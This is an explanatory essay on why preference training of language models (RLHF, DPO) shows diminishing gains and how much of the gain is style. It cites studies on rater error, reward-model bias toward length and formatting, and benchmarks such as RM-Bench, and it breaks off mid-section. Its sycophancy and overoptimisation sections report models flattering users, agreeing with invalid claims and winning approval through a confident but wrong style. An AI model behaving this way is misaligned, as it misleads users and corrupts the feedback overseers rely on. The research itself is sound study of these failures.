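# Why training language models on human preference brings shrinking gains, and how much of the gain is style

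## How preference training works and what a plateau looks like

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers show pairs of answers to people or to another AI model, record which answer they choose, and train the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. The gains come quickly and then flatten, and critics have long suspected that much of the improvement is in presentation, with answers becoming longer, tidier and warmer but not more correct.

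### The pipeline

After pretraining, a language model continues the text it is given. In an example from the RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush's name, then produces fragments of calendar entries and web metadata. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers until it replies like an assistant.

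OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for the steps after that. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to compare answers from the model. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts. For the comparisons, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36), which are the preference data.

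As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the chosen answer in a pair only has to be preferred to the other, and both may be wrong. Raters often score how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers usually reduce the score to a binary choice before training. A preference for a correct answer over a false one then looks the same in the data as a preference for a bulleted answer over a plain one.

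From the pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

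A score therefore reflects how dependably raters choose an answer, which can differ a good deal from how much better the answer is. If 73 of 100 raters pick a list over a paragraph, the list leads by one point. If a serious factual error goes mostly unnoticed and tips the vote only to 55 against 45, the correct answer leads by 0.2 points. Disagreement among raters also limits precision. In the InstructGPT study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy.

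In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training started:

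maximise: average reward − β × KL divergence of the policy from the reference model

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's outputs have moved. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. But the constraint is loose. A large model can change substantially and still satisfy it on the data developers use to measure the divergence, according to *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

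The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

new probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a made-up example, the reference model answers a question with a list 20% of the time and with a paragraph 80% of the time. Both contain the same facts, but the reward model scores the list half a point higher. The optimal policy uses the list 21% of the time at β = 10, 40% at β = 0.5, and 97% at β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward is enough to make the policy choose one format almost every time. Real runs move toward this optimum but stop before reaching it.

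The formula also implies that, at the optimum, training only reweights what the model could already write, because an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. The reweighting could change style, for example by producing more lists, but it could just as well produce more correct solutions. According to Meta's account of Llama 3, quoted by Interconnects, the model sometimes produced the right reasoning but could not select it, and training on preference rankings taught it to do so.

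Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut through the same mathematics. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation above for the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

The rescaling constant Z is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it takes a lot of computation. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. The resulting formula expresses the raters' choices in terms of the policy alone, so developers can train on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation and credits the method with simpler and more stable training. A DPO model still learns the preferences in the pairs, so if they favour lists, it learns to favour lists.

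### Style and substance

Style covers an answer's length, layout, tone and expressed confidence, which can change while its claims stay the same. Substance covers what the answer gets right, such as facts, reasoning, working code and doing what the user asked.

Style and substance are hard to separate in practice. Someone in the middle of a repair may be unable to follow ten correct steps packed into one dense paragraph but able to follow them as a numbered list, even though the list adds no facts.

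In real examples, layout and content tend to change together. Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is, one from a Tülu 3 model after SFT and one from the same model family after DPO. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of prose, while the DPO answer has a numbered list of five points and further lists of applications and challenges. Lambert fairly judges the information similar, but the DPO answer is longer and also brings in inverse reinforcement learning, which the SFT answer doesn't mention. The RLHF Book's illustration of "format" has the same flaw. It compares a plain answer about sleep with a richly formatted one that also contains extra advice (morning light, getting up when you can't sleep).

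In some tasks, choosing a suitable length is part of doing the task well. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and noted that a shorter or longer summary might be better, depending on how a reader weighs brevity against coverage.

Style is hard to separate from quality statistically. *Style over Substance* (2026) audits preference data on descriptions of emotion and finds that a simple predictor scores 65.8 using only the answers' lengths and the identity of the models that wrote them. A fine-tuned judge that reads the text scores 66.5 on the same measure. The close scores suggest that reading the text adds little, but the audit cautions that removing the correlation with style might also remove legitimate signals of quality. For example, better models may write in a recognisable style.

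### Reward, approval and correctness

Arguments about preference training often confuse three quantities that must be measured separately. The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and it is computed automatically at every step. Human approval is measured by asking people to compare answers and choose between them, and developers usually report it as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. To measure correctness, someone must check the answer against a known solution, a unit test or a source.

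InstructGPT's training raised labeller approval, but its effect on correctness varied by task. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so the improvement was not only in style. Yet the same training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation set. Mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced those losses without lowering labeller approval.

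Approval also depends on what raters are asked to value. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of it in the final evaluations.

### What people call a plateau

The word "plateau" gets attached to at least three different curves.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports one pattern, in which task performance improved markedly early in policy training and further data then brought only marginal gains, although the proxy reward kept rising. One of the paper's runs, on a 9-billion-parameter model, raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 after SFT to 52.3. Competition mathematics rose from 48.2 to 51.4, while grade-school mathematics slipped from 85.3 to 85.0. These scores measure correctness, so people may still have preferred the later answers even when the scores had levelled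 off.

Win rates can also level off, partly because of arithmetic. Against a fixed opponent, increasing a score lead from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the win rate, while increasing it from 2 to 3 adds only 7, so steady progress in score looks like a slowdown on a chart of win rates.

The slowdown can also be real. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and retraining the policy, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. They tracked a score rather than a win rate, so the arithmetic above cannot explain the slowdown. But the experiment was small, with a policy of 410 million parameters, and it used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so it is only indirect evidence that human approval levels off. *A Markov Chain Approach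 to Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that two rounds may already capture the main benefit. That result is an approximation for weak preferences, and it assumes that cyclical preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) play only a small part.

The third curve rises, peaks and falls. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation but worse after heavy optimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is called overoptimisation. "Plateau" understates the problem, because quality falls and a developer who looks only at the reward model's scores won't notice.

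### "Just style transfer" and the claims at stake

By about 2023, RLHF had a reputation as "just style transfer". In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes this as the belief that RLHF changes the tone, layout, hedging and length of a model's responses without adding new capability. The strongest version of this belief is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all of its knowledge from pretraining.

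The criticism had decent grounds at the time. Many open datasets took their preferences from GPT-4, which favoured long answers and answers resembling its own, so training on them made other models write more like GPT-4. Scores on automatic chat leaderboards jumped, but gains in wider use lagged behind. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that DPO improved human preference evaluations but lowered benchmark scores.

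Lambert thinks the criticism that preference tuning mostly changes style is now at least partly out of date. His main evidence is Tülu 3, where the DPO stage made the model chattier but also improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following over the SFT checkpoint. He helped build Tülu 3, so he is not a neutral source. His own textbook still describes preference tuning as largely about style, with a smaller improvement in capabilities. It attributes the larger gains on checkable tasks to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

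The dispute bundles together claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Returns diminish. Each further helping of preference training (more pairs, more optimisation, another round) improves a model less than the one before.

2. The measured gain is largely style. If the compared answers had the same length, layout and tone, most of the improvement would disappear.

3. Style is the reason that returns diminish. Gains shrink because training picks up the easy rewards of presentation early and then has little left to collect.

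In an early measurement of style's contribution, Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback and its supervised counterpart. That is a large share, but not enough to show that the gain is largely style. Length is only one part of style, however, so style's total contribution could be larger.

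The causal claim is the hardest of the three to establish, and it does not follow from the other two. It is plausible because, in the made-up example above, once lists make up 97% of the answers, a preference for lists can produce almost no further gain. But noisy labels, an inaccurate reward model or a weak training algorithm could flatten the curve just as well, and Hou and colleagues suspect the reward model and the algorithm. Their gains flattened even though their reward model had also learned from correctness labels in mathematics and code, so its rewards did not depend on taste alone. If style were the main cause, a run whose reward ignored style should gain less at the start and keep improving for longer.

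## What people reward when they compare two answers

A person comparing two chatbot answers can see at a glance which is longer, which has headings and which sounds more confident. Finding out which is right takes work, such as looking up claims or running code, and raters usually have no answer key. The opening words may also sway raters before they reach the substance. Lambert lists this "prefix bias" among the known problems of preference data.

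Checking an answer takes far longer than raters get. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) graded 517 of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions sentence by sentence. This took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer, although they checked wordiness and consistency as well as correctness. Programmers they then asked to judge a few of the answers spent about two minutes on each. Crowd workers can be faster still. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid workers £0.30 to score a pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair.

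Style is likely to influence preference data because raters see nearly every difference in presentation but only some of the differences in correctness. How much this matters depends on how many errors they miss.

### Errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues began with 900 outputs, a mix of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error, and another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. (The paper doesn't give the number of raters.) Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the text in the prompt lowered it much less.

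That could mean that raters don't mind factual errors, or that they don't notice them. A second experiment, with 1,500 outputs, points to the latter. Hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the outputs:

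| Wording | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd marked the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. Even if all the crowd's marks were correct, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in those outputs, compared with at most about half in the cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, but that alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

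Inattention doesn't explain it either. In the first experiment the researchers included some answers to the wrong question, and raters scored them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. The instructions told error-checkers to use Wikipedia or Google, but judging by the pay rate, they spent under three minutes on each pair, making 14 yes-or-no judgements and giving two quality scores. Raters seem to have used their overall impressions to judge what they didn't have time to check. They marked the wrong-question answers as less factual too, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the question.

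In a 2023 paper also called *Style over Substance*, but separate from the 2026 audit of emotion data, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had people compare answers that contained deliberate errors. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, at about 50 or 100 words. Some versions were correct, and others had factual, spelling or grammatical mistakes. The researchers edited the answers where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers compared the versions in pairs, and a separate group of 20 "experts" judged a sample of 200 pairs. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were experts in the language more than in the subject matter.

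Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which work like Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
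| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd would prefer a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one about 58% of the time, while the experts would prefer the short correct answer 69% of the time. The errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The crowd still scored short correct answers (963) almost the same as short answers with major errors (955), while the experts scored them 253 points apart. This is the best evidence that the crowd failed to notice errors, since raters who noticed them but cared more about length would still have given those answers lower accuracy scores. Telling crowd workers to value accuracy may therefore achieve little by itself, though it can change how they weigh the errors they do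 find. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters who had to look for specific errors gave quality scores that matched those errors more closely.

Kabir and colleagues gave their raters much better conditions. Twelve programmers, mostly students, had 20 minutes each to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They could search the web and run the code, and all of them tested code from at least one answer. They still failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven blamed ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. However, the study found no significant link between missed errors and familiarity with the topic.

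These programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time, despite the polish of ChatGPT's answers. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so choosing among its answers at random would have given about 63%. The 77% figure is also based on only about 20 choices. But if the programmers had been good at picking out the correct ChatGPT answers, it should have been well below 63%.

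A made-up example shows how much the catch rate matters. A correct answer in plain prose competes with a wrong answer in a neat list. Raters who notice the error always choose the correct answer, and the rest choose the list 73% of the time. If a share c of raters notice the error:

correct answer's win rate = c + 0.27 × (1 − c)

The correct answer wins most comparisons only if at least 32% of raters notice the error. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study noticed errors about 61% of the time, and at that rate the correct answer would win 72% of comparisons. The authoritative outputs in the other study imply a rate of roughly 9%, at which the correct answer would win only 34%. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

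More expertise and more time both seem to help, but these studies don't show which helps more. Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes per comparison, while the crowd only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. The programmers had expertise, time and tools together. Wen and colleagues later studied raters working under a time limit, but none of the experiments above compared similar raters judging the same answers with and without a time limit. Better raters are also expensive. Lambert considers a preference-data contract of about $500,000 small, and says that developers must book labelling in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

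### Approval without accuracy

A model can win raters' approval by imitating another model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters to copy ChatGPT's outputs. They then had 71 crowd workers compare the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, collecting three ratings per prompt. The raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

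On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after it. It had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time afterward. A second sample from ChatGPT itself matched the first 83% of the time. The share of the model's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, one imitation model gave an overview, a list and a summary in the same order as ChatGPT, but the researchers judged the content completely inaccurate.

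The result is striking, but it doesn't directly show that raters approved bad answers. They judged answers to chat prompts, while the accuracy scores came from a different set of questions, so some of the answers they approved may have been good. The imitation models also followed instructions much better than the untrained models, and raters could fairly reward that.

Ratings levelled off quickly as Gudibande and colleagues added imitation data. By 20 million tokens, 99% of answers already had an authoritative tone, so tone could hardly improve further. The use of lists kept rising toward ChatGPT's level, but the ratings didn't rise with it. Training on questions resembling the test raised the model's score from 20 to 27, so it could still improve on facts. These results fit the idea that easy gains in presentation run out early, although the training was supervised imitation rather than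 preference training.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with them. Agreement can be a matter of style, as with a warm tone, or of substance, as when the answer endorses a false claim.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choice. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped an answer win.

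Sharma and colleagues also asked raters to compare answers that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written answers that confirmed it. Raters tended to prefer the truthful answers, but not reliably. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes more recent studies in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them.

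Agreeing with a user is often correct, which complicates all such findings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset that sampled annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

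When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters' taste for flattery therefore varies with who they are, what they are judging and what instructions they are given. Arena's gap may be large because its voters are judging replies to their own messages. Lambert raises a related question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

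Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded whether or not a claim is valid.

### How far raters agree with one another

Published agreement rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The 72.6% for InstructGPT's labellers is the share of choices that matched. Wu and Aji instead report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.08 between their crowd workers and experts. Zheng and colleagues had earlier reported about 80% agreement between AI judges and crowd workers, but Wu and Aji show that this falls to about 60% when ties and inconsistent votes are included.

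Raters agree most on things they can see. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study scored 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. High agreement doesn't make a judgement correct, because two raters who both miss an error also agree.

Disagreement among raters limits how well any model can predict one rater's choice. At the rate InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other, even a perfect model that always picked the more popular answer would match an individual labeller between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. InstructGPT's reward models matched labellers 72.4% of the time, so they had at most about 11 points left to gain and possibly almost none.

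HH-RLHF gives mixed evidence on whether its labels limit how well choices can be predicted. Sharma and colleagues' regression predicted its choices with 71.3% accuracy from 23 features, and a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data reached about 72%. Such similar results from such different predictors would be a coincidence unless something in the labels limited both. But Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, improved predictions by adding simple measurements to the text. Ten text-only models stayed below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt added, the best reached 0.84. All four measurements come from the text itself, so part of the earlier shortfall must have been due to the models rather than the raters.

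Noise also makes subtle qualities harder to learn. If raters prefer lists by 73 to 27, about 18 comparisons are enough for the margin of error to exclude an even split. If they prefer the answer without a factual error by only 55 to 45, it takes about 380. A model can therefore learn to write lists from far less data than it needs to learn to avoid errors. More data will eventually reveal the weaker preference if the disagreement is random, but it won't correct a mistake that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone.

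### When the longer or clearer answer is better

Preferring a longer or more polished answer is often reasonable. A 100-word answer has room for more advice than a 50-word one, and when asked about helpfulness alone, Wu and Aji's experts favoured the longer versions more strongly than the crowd did. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study liked longer answers only until they became repetitive. Even trust in technical language had some basis, since Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6% of the outputs written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language.

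To show that raters reward style for its own sake, an experiment would have to present the same claims in two different ways. None of these experiments quite does that:

- Hosking and colleagues changed the tone with hidden instructions, but the content changed too. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.
- Wu and Aji came closest, because they controlled length and errors separately. But GPT-4 wrote the versions separately, and in their published example about stress, the answer with spelling mistakes also gives different advice from the clean one.
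- Kabir and colleagues gave both answers the same fonts and text format, but the human and ChatGPT answers often proposed different solutions.
- Gudibande and colleagues compared different models, so style and content varied together.
- Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other features statistically, which can't account for anything their 23 features left out.

The evidence that raters miss errors is stronger than the evidence that they prefer certain styles for their own sake. Researchers can show that raters miss errors as long as they know which answers are wrong, but measuring how many votes are due to style alone requires comparing answers that have the same content and differ only in style.

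All five experiments also date from 2023. Current models make fewer errors than the ones tested then, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot, so style could influence raters' choices more even if their tastes stay the same. When both answers are correct, choosing the better-presented one does no harm, but it teaches the model only about presentation. When one answer contains a subtle error, fewer raters will catch it. As models improve, preference data from ordinary raters would therefore teach them less about correctness, unless developers find harder prompts or raters who can check the answers.

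## How reward models pick up and enlarge a taste for style

Preference data record which answer a rater chose, but not why. A reward model therefore learns to give higher scores to whatever tends to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Presentation differs in most pairs, and detecting the difference requires no knowledge of the subject.

### From a small tilt to a constant preference

For each pair, training measures how badly the reward model predicted the rater's choice:

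loss = −log P(the rater's choice)

The Bradley-Terry formula gives P, the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer, from the difference between the two answers' scores. Each training step lowers the loss by raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the rejected one's, and the step is larger when the model had scored the rejected answer higher. Features the two answers share cancel out, but any feature that appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones can come to raise an answer's score, even if no rater cared about it.

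Raters choose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets, according to measurements by Singhal and colleagues cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). A rate in this range can arise even if raters ignore length. In a made-up dataset of 1,200 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer is longer in 800 pairs. If raters choose the correct answer 75% of the time regardless of length, they choose the longer answer in 600 of those 800 pairs and in 100 of the other 400, where the longer answer is wrong. The total is 700 of 1,200 pairs, or 58%.

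Now suppose that the reward model can measure length but not correctness. It minimises its loss by scoring the longer answer log(700/500) = 0.34 points higher, which corresponds to a 58% chance of being chosen, the same as the raters' overall rate. But this gives the longer answer the higher score in all 1,200 pairs. In the 400 pairs where the longer answer is wrong, the reward model always scores the wrong answer higher, though the raters chose it only 25% of the time.

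Policy training enlarges the preference for length again, as in the earlier example with lists. If the starting policy writes the longer version half the time and the reward model scores that version 0.34 points higher, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes it 97% of the time.

A reward model that could recognise correct answers would fit these data much better, with an average loss of 0.56 per pair, compared with 0.68 for the length rule and 0.69 for guessing. Training therefore favours correctness wherever the model can detect it. But length is much easier to detect than a bug or a false date. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that the neurons that most closely track length, bold text and similar features are mainly in reward models' early layers. This fits the idea that such features take little processing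 to extract.

### Why the data can't settle what raters wanted

Preference data underdetermine the reward because many different scoring rules can fit the same choices equally well. If every longer answer in a dataset is also more thorough, one rule could give a point for thoroughness, another a point for length, and a third half a point for each. All three would have the same loss, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. The rules would give different scores to answers that are long but not thorough, and rewarding length encourages a policy to write such answers.

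Real datasets contain pairs in which the longer answer isn't the more thorough one, so with enough data a reward model could in principle learn to score length and thoroughness separately. But it can use those pairs only if it can detect both features. In the made-up dataset, the longer answer is wrong in a third of the pairs, and those pairs don't help a model that can't recognise a wrong answer.

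Testing the reward model on fresh pairs from the same source won't reveal the problem either. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treat length as a confounder, something correlated with quality that also influences the labels. They point out that a reward model could rely on such a shortcut and still score almost perfectly on held-out data, where the same correlation holds. Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), in the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, the preferred answer often puts its result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after "# Answer". A model could get many of those pairs right from the notation alone.

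As with raters, finding out what a reward model responds to means changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest fixed.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested whether preference models favor formatted answers. For each format, they took 200 chatbot answers that used it, made a copy of each without it, and had preference models compare the two versions. A model with no bias toward the format would pick the formatted version 50% of the time.

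They also counted formats in the chosen and rejected answers of several datasets. One was the training data for FsfairX, an open Bradley-Terry reward model, so the model's choices can be compared with the data it learned from. For each format, the first two columns of figures in the table give the percentage of answers using it that raters chose, calculated from these counts. The other two show how often a model picked the formatted version in the controlled test.

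| Format | Chosen by people in Chatbot Arena | Chosen in FsfairX's training data | Picked by FsfairX | Picked by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 63 | 58 | 95.5 | 89.5 |
| Lists | 55 | 58 | 68.5 | 75.8 |
| Links | 53 | 53 | 64.5 | 87.3 |
| Affirmative opening | 53 | 52 | 59.5 | 88.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 54 | 49 | 28.5 | 80.5 |
| Emojis | 54 | 45 | 15.0 | 86.8 |

In every row, FsfairX leans the same way as its training data, but further. It turned a 58% tilt toward bold text into a near-constant preference, and a mild tilt against emojis into a strong one. The worked example predicts this pattern, because even a tiny score difference decides every comparison if it always favors the same side. The table doesn't show how large the score differences were. The data columns understate the tilt somewhat, since they include pairs in which both answers used the format.

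GPT-4 Turbo picked the formatted version most of the time in every row. People seem to prefer formatting less strongly, but Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the stripped pairs. The Arena figures may partly reflect better models using more formatting.

Not every preference model favored every format. Zephyr, a DPO model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, showed no preference for or against lists and chose the bold version only 37.5% of the time. GPT-4 had labelled UltraFeedback by grading instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reduced formatting's influence on the labels.

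The researchers then created a bias deliberately. They removed every pair containing lists or bold text from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the list version 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added pairs that differed only in the list and always marked the list version as better. Adding 0.14% more data this way raised the rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. Since the unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

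These results show how quickly a reward model can learn a format, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The response with a list was the preferred one in every added pair, and no other training pairs contained a list. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other pairs in which the list is sometimes rejected would dilute the effect of 500 such pairs.

DPO with these reward models made a Llama 3 model use more lists and bold text, even when the reward model was trained on the data with those formats removed. The bias grew faster when the Llama model kept generating new answers for the reward model to label. After 20,000 prompts, the bias matched the level that ordinary DPO reached after 60,000.

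### Padding, jargon and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' judgments with people's on the same altered answers. It tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions.

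The study used 100 questions per feature. Three crowd workers judged each pair, except for the vagueness pairs, which the researchers judged themselves. Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. All four had been trained on the Skywork preference data, a popular open collection.

The reward models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about as often, so this is poor evidence that reward models exaggerate human preferences. Length is better evidence, because the models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in only 33.7%. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models also chose vague answers much more often than the researchers did. On sycophancy the reward models were close to people, who chose the more flattering answer roughly 50% of the time. The three commercial models that the study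 tested as AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

People who disliked the longer versions may still like detail. GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, which mostly encourages padding. The rewrites also didn't always change length alone. In the published example, GPT-4o lengthened a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise but also added technical terms and a recommendation of 30 minutes a day.

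Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Because the signs are opposite, the difference is greater than Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest when they describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's.

### When the polished answer is wrong

Padding and bold text do limited harm if the reward model still ranks correct answers first. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it does, using correct and incorrect answers to more than 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a reward model can't succeed simply by recognising the stronger author. For chat, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, which human annotators checked. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used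 unit tests or known solutions to find one correct and one incorrect answer.

GPT-4o then rewrote each answer so that it existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

- Easy: the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
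- Hard: the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct sentence.

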